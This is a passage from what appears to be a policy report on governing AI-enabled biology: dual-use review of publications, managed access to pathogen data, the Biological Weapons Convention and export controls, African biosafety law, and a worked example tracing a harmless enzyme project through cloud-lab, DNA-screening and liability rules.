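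The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee after the H5N1 dispute to review papers that raise dual-use concerns. It has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. That record could mean that papers dangerous enough to reject are rare, or that a committee finds it hard to refuse finished work. A rejection would also have limited effect, because the authors could submit the paper to another journal.

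Researchers can also post a paper themselves on a preprint server. The biology servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous material and review higher-risk ones more closely. ArXiv, which hosts much of the research on AI, receives about 20,000 papers a month and publishes them without peer review. It uses AI to look for worrying submissions, but Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told a workshop that people searching for something to exploit probably have more resources than arXiv does.

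Under the July 2026 policy, the risk plan for a laboratory project may include notifying a journal before the scientists submit a paper, which could give editors more time to find reviewers. A purely computational project would not normally have such a plan, so editors would usually get no advance notice of a paper describing a new virus model.

### The workshop of April 2025

Participants in the National Academies workshop discussed these problems in computational research. They spoke for themselves and adopted no joint recommendations. Many supported assessing risks earlier, perhaps when a scientist applies for a grant, and scaling any controls to the risk. Some suggested that scientists register computational projects in advance, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Others proposed a list of worrying capabilities, or a short document with each model that describes its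 training data and uses.

They disagreed about who should do the work. Vinson suggested that funders could require risk assessments. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, replied that a funder usually knows less about a model than its developers do. Imperiale agreed that scientists know their own work best but said they are often unaware of its risks. He himself had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention before he joined the federal advisory board. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad thought tiered access would be fairly easy to build but did not want to make scientists responsible for running it.

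Participants also disagreed about whether partial access can work. Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv, favoured releasing information in steps and being "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore objected that a biological design system is hard to release in pieces, and that its owner loses control once anyone has a copy. His objection is convincing for downloads but applies much less to a secure environment or an API, whose users never receive a copy.

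Imperiale went further and questioned whether total openness should remain the default, because biology has become cheaper and more people can do it. Gigi Gronvall warned that sharing knowledge only with legitimate users is extremely difficult in practice, and that every restriction has drawbacks.

### What openness contributes

Scientists share data so that others can check it. Feilim Mac Gabhann, an editor of *PLOS Computational Biology*, told the workshop that 98 per cent of published computational studies share their code. Sigurðsson described an error in an astronomical calculation that researchers could correct because the work was open, though they did so only decades later, when cheaper computing made the calculation easy to repeat.

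A secure environment would allow some of this checking. An outside scientist could run the same analysis on the same data, and some environments publish a log of every job. But fewer people would look at the data, and most would need a reason to apply for access. Errors that people usually find by chance while working on another question would probably go unnoticed for longer.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the University of Virginia academic who wrote about academic incentives for managed access, tests the proposal more directly by applying it to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and vaccine developers were using such work to choose their candidates. Much of the functional data from these studies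 might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a serious outbreak, but a panel would have had to recognise one in January 2020, before anyone knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread. Linking the exception to an official emergency would also have been slow, because the World Health Organization did not declare one until 30 January, 20 days after the genome was published. A safer rule would automatically exempt any virus newly found in people and let the board restrict particular datasets later. Some sensitive data would be released, but a delay during those weeks could lead to many more deaths than the restriction would be likely to prevent.

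Gronvall gave H5N1 as an example of the harm limits can do. The virus now circulates in birds, cows and other animals, and she said scientists know too little about it partly because research on it has been so hard to do. Those difficulties came mostly from limits on experiments, so they are weaker evidence against limits on who can download the results. But they do show that rules for a few dangerous projects can discourage useful work on the same virus.

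Poorer countries have reason to distrust those who control access to pathogen data. GISAID, the largest database of viral sequences and a central resource during the COVID-19 pandemic, already controls access. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* reports complaints that GISAID's governance is opaque and that users have lost access without good reason. GISAID also had an unexpected interruption in October 2025. A scientist in a small laboratory who loses access during an outbreak may have no other source of sequences.

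Open data does not guarantee fairness either. Wellcome, a large British research funder that is consulting on the future of open data, says that openness can speed up discovery but may reinforce inequalities. A country may share a virus sample's sequence and see a foreign company develop a vaccine that the country cannot afford. Some governments have responded by claiming sovereign control over sequence data, as Strobeyko describes, and such claims can also slow sharing. The *Science* proposal asks governments not to exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. To meet that request, governments would need to provide free computing and a fast appeals process, and accept local institutions as sponsors.

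Free expression is another reason for caution. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, but a law that stopped a privately funded American from publishing results would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment. Bloomfield and colleagues give this as one of several reasons governments should be wary of restricting data. A narrow rule with clear definitions would be easier to defend in court than a general power to withhold whatever officials consider dangerous.

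### What limits could achieve

Supporters of limits are right that publication is irreversible. Sigurðsson said that arXiv can correct or remove a paper but that "the content is forever", and that removal may draw attention to it. This favours reviewing sensitive data before release, even if the reviewers later decide to open it, because a mistaken restriction causes delay but can be reversed.

Published work can also attract people who want to misuse it. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug discovery company, used its AI model to design molecules resembling a known chemical weapon, as a warning about what such software could do. The resulting article was mistakenly open to everyone for a month. People with malicious aims later asked him for help, and he refused. He told the workshop that he had no training in dual-use research and that, as the company's owner, he was his own oversight. His case involved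 chemicals, and a chemical design is easier to turn into a working product than a virus design.

Sigurðsson considers most restrictions futile because they only delay the spread of knowledge. How much a delay matters depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. A RAND analysis summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* finds that limits on information or materials might stop individuals with few resources, while states and other capable groups could get around them. A delay of several years could matter for a person who has only a computer and an open-weight model, but a laboratory that can measure thousands of viral mutations does not need another group's dataset.

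Many virologists doubt that the danger is close. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) analysed interviews with 20 experts, 19 of them academic virologists. Almost none thought any computational experiment should be off limits. Several asked why AI would be better than nature at making a pathogen more dangerous, given that scientists cannot do this routinely. A few favoured controlled settings for some work. The sample was small, and 54 of the 84 people invited never replied. The interviews took place in mid-2024, before Evo 2 and the AI-designed phages, and the virologists expected their opinions to change.

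The claim that limits would place little burden on most scientists is true of biology as a whole, since researchers who study cancer, crops or bacteria would rarely encounter the rules, but it is less true of virology. BDL-1 covers sequences from every virus that infects a eukaryote, so a plant scientist who sequences a new tomato virus would have to put the data behind a login. BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect far fewer datasets, but some of these contain measurements of immune escape and drug resistance that vaccine and drug developers use. Nobody appears to have counted how many projects each level would cover, or measured how long approval would take.

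Limits also do nothing to increase the benefits of the data. *Governance strategies for biological AI* (Lu and Lewis, 2025) objects that policy on biological AI concentrates too much on preventing misuse, and calls for governments to invest in uses that serve public priorities. A secure platform could help prevent misuse and support such uses if it gave vaccine researchers better-organised data and free computing in return for undergoing the checks.

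The evidence supports a smaller version of the proposal that covers new functional data at BDL-3 and BDL-4 and leaves ordinary sequences open. A funder could try this with a few of its own grants before anyone writes a law. It could record how many datasets qualified, how long users waited for access and how many users gave up. It could also compare models trained with and without the restricted data. If the data made little difference to the models, the funder could release it.

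## The Biological Weapons Convention and other international instruments

Funders, journals and data boards can limit what scientists share, but their rules often apply only within one country, and DNA and model weights cross borders easily. The main international rule is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that took effect in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to The Washington Times (2025).

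### A ban based on purpose

Each member of the BWC promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons in war.

The BWC has no list of forbidden pathogens. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains the underlying principle, which analysts call the general purpose criterion. Members may hold a dangerous agent only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore extends to undiscovered pathogens. It applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers AI-designed viruses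 as well as natural ones. A vaccine laboratory could lawfully make a small amount of an AI-designed virus to test a treatment, but a government that made large stocks of it would struggle to give a peaceful explanation.

Like Britain's Biological Weapons Act, the ban deals with physical things and is harder to apply to software. A government that lets its universities publish models for medical research has no hostile purpose, so the ban does not affect papers or model weights published openly in good faith.

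### States, scientists and Article IV

The BWC binds states, so a scientist or company cannot break it directly. Article IV requires each member to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory, including those of private people and companies. Britain's Biological Weapons Act and the weapons articles of China's Biosecurity Law are examples of such measures. Some countries have weaker laws or none. CBW Events notes that some governments cannot find parliamentary time for the legislation, while others pass it but lack the money to enforce it.

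Each member decides for itself which measures are necessary. The members do not appear to have read "prevent" as obliging governments to check the riskiest biological AI models before release, though one could argue that it does.

A country in the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

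The BWC also has no inspectors. Inspectors at a chemical or nuclear plant can compare the amount of material going in with the amount coming out, but according to CBW Events, this works poorly in biology because organisms reproduce and die. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, adds that the same equipment can produce a medicine or a weapon, so a visitor cannot immediately tell which one a laboratory intends to make. AI would probably make inspection harder, since a weapons programme could do more of its early work on ordinary computers.

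Government experts identified 21 possible verification measures in 1993, and the members then spent years negotiating a binding protocol. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States refused to support the result. The United States (2021) later maintained that such a regime would not be an effective way to ensure compliance. Members still send each other reports on matters such as their laboratories, but they did not design these reports to test compliance.

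### The working group of 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its draft report would create a mechanism for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a separate group to study compliance and verification.

The science mechanism matters most for AI. It would have a small committee of independent experts and a larger Review Group open to every member state. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, which might include AI-designed genomes. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), negotiators provisionally agreed in August 2026 that the Review Group would report every year, but had not settled how far the mechanism must work by consensus. If every expert had to approve every sentence, a report on a fast-moving subject could contain very little.

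The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between new capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. But the treaty's members may not mention AI much in the final text. In 2025 some delegates wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic", because a list of today's technologies would soon be out of date. That is sensible for a document that must last for years, provided the science mechanism can examine particular tools.

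The members broadly agree that they need the verification group but disagree about what it should do. The United States wants it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Others want it to consider more of the treaty, including Article X, which Shearer, Vahey and colleagues describe as a duty to cooperate and to ensure the broadest access to biology for peaceful purposes. Importing countries can use Article X to argue against export controls, and the working group has found that dispute especially hard to resolve.

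Funding is also short. Even without inspections, the verification group would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's current annual budget. NTI proposes a cheaper kind of scrutiny, an international assessment of how well each country complies. It would be modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies.

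None of these bodies exists yet. The working group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that raised objections in recent sessions. The group missed its target of finishing in 2025. That December, Russia also blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of member states, which ended after one day.

By the end of August 2026, negotiators had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or in informal talks. Even the formally agreed passages are provisional until members accept the whole document. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). If it succeeds, a conference in 2027 could adopt the results. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, is optimistic but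 has warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised most observers because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

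The announcement came without a plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an analyst who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, records that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that no US department published a paper explaining the announcement. The United States also submitted no paper to the working group that December.

Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the opening question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their reports to other members, flag worrying research, detect an outbreak early, trace its origin and improve DNA screening. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

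These uses are plausible, and some would be valuable. A health ministry with few staff, for example, might welcome help with its annual report. But software cannot settle what counts as a violation or make a government admit inspectors. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, but could increase trust by helping them compare and interpret information.

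CBW Events asks whether governments would train a shared system on classified information that might then leak, and whether they would trust a finding when nobody could see how the system had reached it. An accused government would almost certainly raise the second concern.

Fluegel urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical weaknesses. He suggested that the United States supply American AI tools to poorer members, which would both promote US industry and support Article X. Little seems to have come of the opening so far. When the August 2026 session began, Iran had submitted the only working paper, on attacks against peaceful biological facilities. During the session, the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

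### Resolution 1540 and export controls

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, covers terrorists and other private actors more directly than the BWC does. It binds every UN member, including the few that have not joined the BWC. Governments must ban private actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also secure related materials and control their export.

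The resolution defines related materials to include technology that could help someone design a weapon, if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government could therefore bring a biological model under the resolution by adding it to its national control list, but the resolution does not require this. A Security Council committee collects reports on what countries have done, but it cannot fine those that do little.

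Many countries take their export lists from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement between 42 countries and the EU. Its members agree on which pathogens, equipment, technology and software need an export licence, and each applies the lists through its own law. A company that exports a listed item without a licence can face prosecution at home. The lists include certain DNA synthesizers and software for them, but do not appear to name biological foundation models. China and Russia are not members, though both have their own export controls.

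The Australia Group's controls on technology exempt basic scientific research and information "in the public domain", meaning information available without restrictions on its further distribution. A published paper normally qualifies, but an unpublished manuscript may not, which is how the Dutch government could require a licence for Ron Fouchier's paper on bird flu. A Dutch court upheld that requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside two years later without deciding whether the paper needed a licence.

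The same reasoning would probably exempt open weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful closed models, but not models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

This exemption could discourage laboratories from restricting access to their models. Suppose a country put a type of virus model on its control list. A laboratory that shared the model only with vetted scientists abroad might need a licence for each of them, because the model would not be in the public domain. If the laboratory posted the weights for everyone, it might not need a licence at all. Governments that want to encourage managed access could solve this by offering a general licence to hosts that check their users properly.

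### Guidance, standards and promises

Several other international texts address the same risks without creating legal duties.

| Text | Status | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) framework for responsible use of the life sciences, 2022 | Voluntary guidance | WHO; it has no signatories |
| ISO 20688-2, on making synthetic genes, 2024 | Voluntary technical standard | The International Organization for Standardization; companies choose to follow it |
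| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political statement | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | Company promises | 16 AI companies at launch, and a few more later |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Political statement | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |

The WHO framework covers biosafety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research. It offers principles and checklists that governments, funders, institutions and publishers can adapt, which makes it useful to a country writing its first policy. It does not specify which biological AI models need review before release.

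The ISO standard is narrower and easier to check. It deals mainly with the quality of manufactured DNA, but it also requires suppliers to screen orders and customers. It becomes binding on a supplier if a government refers to it in a law or a buyer puts it in a contract.

The two AI summits concerned general-purpose models. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below their own thresholds. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from one of these companies, the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). The ministers at Seoul recognised that a model might help private groups obtain biological weapons. None of these documents contains a penalty, and university laboratories that build protein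 models did not sign them.

Governments also disagree about the least binding texts. In 2022 the United States wanted BWC members to endorse the Tianjin guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct. By August 2026 it wanted to delete the sentence that mentioned them, while China was willing to accept "acknowledge" instead of "endorse".

Two non-governmental bodies do more practical work, though neither can require a developer to open its records. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), founded in Geneva with NTI's help, offers free software for screening DNA orders, which small suppliers can use without waiting for their governments to act. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together experts from different countries to discuss the risks of biological AI, and publishes a review of new capabilities every six months. In the spring 2026 review, Teran warns that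 companies increasingly build their tools on private datasets, which may make it harder for outsiders to see what the tools can do.

### What African countries have and lack

Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026) reviewed biosafety and AI rules across Africa in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*. They found a good deal of law on genetically modified organisms. Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and South Africa regulate research on these organisms and their release. Nigeria extended its law to gene editing and synthetic biology in 2019, and Botswana has a statute that implements the Biological Weapons Convention.

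Nearly all of these laws apply only once there is physical material to regulate. Ethiopia's biosafety law, for example, regulates the import, export, transit, contained use and release of modified organisms, so it does not apply while a scientist is designing one on a computer. Masisi and colleagues found no instrument in their review that requires scientists to tell a biosafety committee when they have used AI in a design.

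The AI strategies of Nigeria and Kenya promote innovation and the responsible use of software but do not address biological design. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after concerns about the integrity of the evidence behind it. Data protection laws in several countries protect personal information, but none sets specific rules for biological sequence data based on what a model might learn from it.

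These gaps resemble those in richer countries, where most rules also apply only once physical work begins. Many African countries have the additional problem of depending on foreign suppliers for DNA, computing and AI models. If a Ghanaian university orders an AI-designed gene from abroad, the supplier's policy may be the only check on the order. The university's biosafety committee may have nobody who understands the model. There are few inspectors. Masisi and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of researchers have access to high-performance computing.

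They recommend adding questions about AI to existing biosafety reviews, training reviewers in computational biology and setting basic expectations for DNA screening, rather than passing a large new AI law. A committee could start by adding one question to its application form. This would take very little work, but the answers will help only if someone on the committee can assess them.

### A global regime or shared markets

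At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he also wanted common standards for testing models and better verification systems. The BWC already bans making biological weapons, however they are designed, so the testing standards and verification systems would add more than another ban would. The United States opposed a global regulator and preferred that governments build their own expertise and share good practice.

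A global regime would have advantages. Masisi and colleagues describe projects in which scientists design something in one country, buy the DNA from a second and test it in a third, so no authority sees the whole project. If only some countries have rules, people can also move their work or orders to countries without them. A treaty gives small countries a say in its terms, and it can bind governments, which are most capable of running a large weapons programme.

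BWC members have not agreed on verification in half a century, and the consensus rule makes quick progress unlikely. Mehta and Hopkins argue that DNA screening may spread around the world without multilateral diplomacy because foreign suppliers want to sell in the American market. Shared standards such as ISO's make that spread easier.

For screening DNA orders, the evidence favours market pressure over a treaty. The largest suppliers began screening long before any government required it, and a supplier can change its procedures faster than diplomats can negotiate a treaty. However, suppliers that sell only in their own country face little of this pressure, and countries with small markets have to accept standards written by others.

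Controlling market access gives countries much less influence over open-weight models. Evo 2 is free to download, so its developer loses no sales by ignoring another country's rules. But developers need grants, computing time and journals that will publish their work. Research funders in several countries could therefore require the same risk assessment before a grantee releases a model trained on dangerous pathogens, and they could begin before the BWC's members reach any agreement.

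## One project followed through all the rules

A project that crosses borders will face different rules in each place until funders or governments agree on common ones. Suppose a team at an American university uses a federal grant to train a genome model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion nucleotides of public sequences from soil bacteria. The team posts the weights and a preprint online. A privately funded company downloads the model and uses it to design an enzyme for a cold-water laundry detergent. The company plans its tests with a commercial chatbot, orders the gene from a DNA supplier and pays a remote automated laboratory to make the enzyme.

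The project is harmless, so its duties under the rules are a fair sample of the burden on ordinary science. Where the rules impose no duties on it, they would often impose none on a riskier model either.

### Training and releasing the model

In the United States, the July 2026 policy requires an attestation from the lead scientist and a certification from a university official. Both should be quick because the team won't handle any organisms. The policy also requires the application to name key personnel and foreign collaborators. Anyone who contributes substantively, paid or not, counts as key personnel. A co-developer at a listed institute in China would therefore make the project ineligible for federal money, but a stranger in China who later downloads the weights would not affect its eligibility.

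A team in Munich would have no such attestation to sign. The EU's AI Act excludes models built solely for research, and the proposed Biotech Act places no duty on people who train biological models. A team in Manchester would find no official guidance on biological AI tools. In Shanghai, the university's ethics committee would have to decide whether the project was sensitive. The team might also have to assign the project a risk class under the Biosecurity Law, if officials interpret the law as covering computational work.

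Posting the weights does not appear to require permission in any of these places. The model is not on any known export control list, and weights that anyone can download would probably count as public information. Any team member who has signed the protein designers' code has promised to look for serious risks before release.

The preprint server will screen the paper. Under the July policy, if a journal asks authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, authors must also describe their precautions and any review by their institution. Editors could also give papers on potentially dangerous work a stricter review. A paper about soil bacteria would need neither the description nor the stricter review.

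### The chatbot and the DNA order

The university has no record of what the company does with the model after downloading it. When the company asks a chatbot for advice, any legal duties fall mainly on the chatbot's developer. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the AI Act adds duties for providers that supply the EU market. Britain tests models by agreement, and China has so far issued only guidance on biological misuse. The company has to obey the chatbot's terms of use, and its questions about stain removal are unlikely to trigger a biological filter.

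The DNA order comes under different rules depending on where the company is. In Boston, a private company may buy from anyone, but if it chooses a supplier certified under NSTM-6, that policy's checks apply to the order. If the company is in Lyon, its supplier would not have to check the customer under the proposed Biotech Act, because a detergent enzyme would not be on the list of products of concern. The supplier would still have to compare the order with the list to find that out.

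A British supplier should carry out the customer checks in the guidance even for this order, but faces no penalty for skipping them. In China, whether the purchase must be registered depends on control lists that do not appear to be public.

### The remote laboratory

A cloud laboratory is a set of laboratory robots that customers control over the internet. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how one works. The company creates a profile with its affiliation and payment details, plans the experiment in the provider's software and ships its DNA to the laboratory. The robots run the tests while the company watches the data and adjusts the instructions. The provider then sends back the results and sometimes the product.

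In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced an experiment in which an AI model, GPT-5, took the customer's place at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. Its goal was to make a protein more cheaply using cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 wrote recipes for the mixture, the robots tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

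*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports a cost of $422 per gram after six rounds, compared with $698 for the best earlier result. It counts 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580. Both accounts concern one harmless fluorescent protein, and OpenAI accepts that the result may not carry over to other proteins.

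People did a lot of the work. They prepared and loaded the materials, corrected ingredients that the robots could not dispense accurately, and improved both the DNA template and the cell extract. The record cost comes from reactions in small tubes, which staff tested by hand and which make more protein than reactions on the robots' plates. Performance jumped when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and a key paper, but the better template and extract were introduced in the same round, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) also cautions against crediting AI with all the gains.

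Before the robots ran each design, software checked only that the experiment was properly specified and physically possible. The software limited GPT-5 to a list of ingredients, but GPT-5 could suggest additions and people decided which to buy. This approval seems to have been a practical arrangement, and for biosecurity OpenAI relied on its own Preparedness Framework.

None of the four jurisdictions appears to have a law written for cloud laboratories. The 2024 American framework for DNA orders did define the term, as a "highly automated research laboratory" with varied equipment, according to *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. General rules still apply to the work done in these laboratories. In Britain, the genetic modification regulations would cover putting the enzyme's gene into a living microbe, but probably not a cell-free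 test. In China, the Biosecurity Law would require the laboratory to assign the work a risk class, which should be low for a detergent enzyme.

The July 2026 policy may apply indirectly to American cloud laboratories. It defines a research institution to include companies, and an institution that receives federal life sciences money must evaluate all the life sciences research it conducts. On a literal reading, a cloud laboratory with one federal research award would have to evaluate every private customer's experiment too. The detergent company would then come under a form of federal review that it had avoided by using private money. Agencies' guidance could confirm or narrow this reading.

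If the laboratory is abroad, export controls can apply both when the company sends its sample and instructions and when the provider returns the results. Items that are not on the control lists can also need a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that they may be used in a weapons programme. The detergent project would need no licence. Even for more sensitive work, Brockmann and colleagues expect that most results, such as an improved DNA sequence, could qualify for the exemption for basic research. They worry most that start-ups and universities often do not know about these duties, and so want governments to seek out cloud laboratories and offer them guidance.

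They also describe limits on cloud laboratories. Customers still need laboratory experience to plan an experiment and spot mistakes, and some techniques have no suitable robot. There appear to be few facilities. The first were in the United States and Britain, with later ones in China, Canada and Singapore. A small industry could agree on common customer checks fairly quickly, as five DNA companies did in 2009, and that would be a sensible first step before a dedicated law.

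### The instruments compared

In the table, "not covered" means that the instrument has no specific rule on the subject. Other laws may still apply.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Trigger | Sanction | Publication | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Select Agent Program | Holders and users of listed agents | Possession, use or transfer | Legal penalties | Not covered | Not covered |
| US policy of July 2026 | Applicants for federal life sciences money and their institutions | Risky work on an organism, or a listed foreign entity | Loss of funding, ineligibility, false-claims liability | Risk plan may require notice to a journal | No review before release |
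| US NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that seek certification | Purchase of DNA, RNA or a synthesizer | Loss of funding, false-claims liability | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Up to $1 million per violation | Developer must publish its safety framework | Allowed |
| Company safety frameworks | The company | A model reaches a capability threshold | Reputation, unless a law adds penalties | Company decides | Company decides |
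| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Supply in the EU; more duties for systemic risk | Enforcement by the Commission | Not covered | Fewer duties, unless systemic risk |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed) | Suppliers and users of listed products | Supply or use of a listed product | Fines of up to 5% of turnover for businesses | Unclear | Experts may issue an alert |
| British screening guidance | Nobody, but it addresses suppliers and users | An order for synthetic DNA or RNA | None | Not covered | Not covered |
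| British weapons, pathogen and genetic modification laws | Anyone doing the regulated work | Hostile purpose, listed material or modified organism | Up to life imprisonment for weapons offences | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's Biosecurity Law | Anyone doing biotechnology research | Risk class, pathogen work or controlled purchase | Fines, confiscation, bans | Not covered, except transfers of human genetic data | Unclear |
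| China's ethics review measures | Institutions and companies | Ethically sensitive research | Action by supervising ministries | Committee may consider it | Committee may consider it |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | Regulators may adopt it | None | Not covered | Warns of misuse, but requires no review |
| Protein designers' code | Scientists who sign | Their own judgement of risk | None | Open by default | Open by default |
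| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | Scientists with new pathogen data | Sensitivity of the data | Not settled | Restricts the most sensitive data | No export of models trained on the most hazardous data |
| National export controls | Exporters | Sending listed items or technology abroad | Prosecution | Public information exempt | Probably exempt once public |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member states | No peaceful justification | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Not covered if in good faith | Not covered if in good faith |

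### Changing one fact at a time

If a foundation pays for the university's model, the lead scientist makes no federal application and so has no attestation to sign. The university must still evaluate the project if it takes federal life sciences money for anything else. The funding ban on work with listed foreign entities does not apply, but the university has to monitor for such links. If the university takes no federal life sciences money at all, the July policy only encourages it to follow similar procedures. The main rules in the EU, Britain and China apply whoever pays.

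If the university keeps the weights and offers the model through an interface, it can check who uses the model, though no law in the four jurisdictions seems to require this. It could adopt the "know your scientist" checks that Feldman and colleagues propose. They rely heavily on identity because software cannot yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. The exemption for public information might no longer apply to the model, but this matters only if the model is on a control list.

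A larger model would bring new duties only if training it took far more compute. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Evo 2, training this one takes about 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. About eight times as much would have crossed the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, now revoked. The EU's threshold is about 830 times this model's training compute and California's about 8,300 times, and both laws have other conditions that the model might not meet. Britain has no compute threshold for such models, and neither does China's Biosecurity Law.

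Buying the gene from a foreign supplier changes little for a private American company, which can already choose any supplier. A university with federal life sciences money would need a certified supplier, whether American or foreign. The Senate's screening bill would remove this difference. AEI also points to the narrower Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would direct NIST to develop technical standards. Mehta and Hopkins suggest also using government purchasing, so a company that sold detergent to federal agencies might have to use a screened supplier even if it had never received a grant.

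A British company that ordered abroad would rely on the foreign supplier's own practices. In the EU and China, the buyer's duties would still depend on whether the gene was on an official list.

### Who pays for harm

If the enzyme gives workers at the detergent factory asthma, in most legal systems they would have to show who or what caused the illness, and often that somebody was careless. The company is the obvious defendant because it chose the enzyme and knew how workers would handle it. It might blame the laboratory for missing a warning sign or the chatbot for recommending poor tests. Suing the university would be harder because it gave away a general research tool and never knew about the detergent.

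NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains why responsibility is hard to assign when the work is shared. The AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them sees the whole project. An infectious release would be even harder to handle than the asthma case, because it could keep spreading after the laboratory stopped work. Victims in several countries might not know which court to use or whose insurance would pay.

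Courts have begun to receive claims about chatbots, but none of the cases NTI describes involves biology. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a case over a teenager's death. A father sued Google in March over his son's suicide, and in September British Columbia accused OpenAI of failing to alert the police to threats before a mass shooting. These disputes may show what precautions courts expect from AI companies, but a case that settles produces no ruling for later courts to follow.

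Insurance could influence behaviour before any harm occurs. NTI notes that insurers can encourage safer practice through prices and conditions of cover. An insurer could, for example, require a cloud laboratory to verify its customers and accept DNA only from suppliers that screen. These conditions would apply to private companies that NSTM-6 does not bind. But insurers set prices from past claims, and AI-designed biology has produced few. Insurance is better suited to contamination that closes a laboratory for a month than to an outbreak whose costs could exceed everything the laboratory and its insurer own.

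### How other mappings compare

The detergent project points to four gaps: nobody has to assess a biological model before its weights become public, private buyers of DNA can often avoid screened suppliers, few rules are specific to cloud laboratories, and it is unclear who is responsible for harm. Independent studies support the first two better than the last two.

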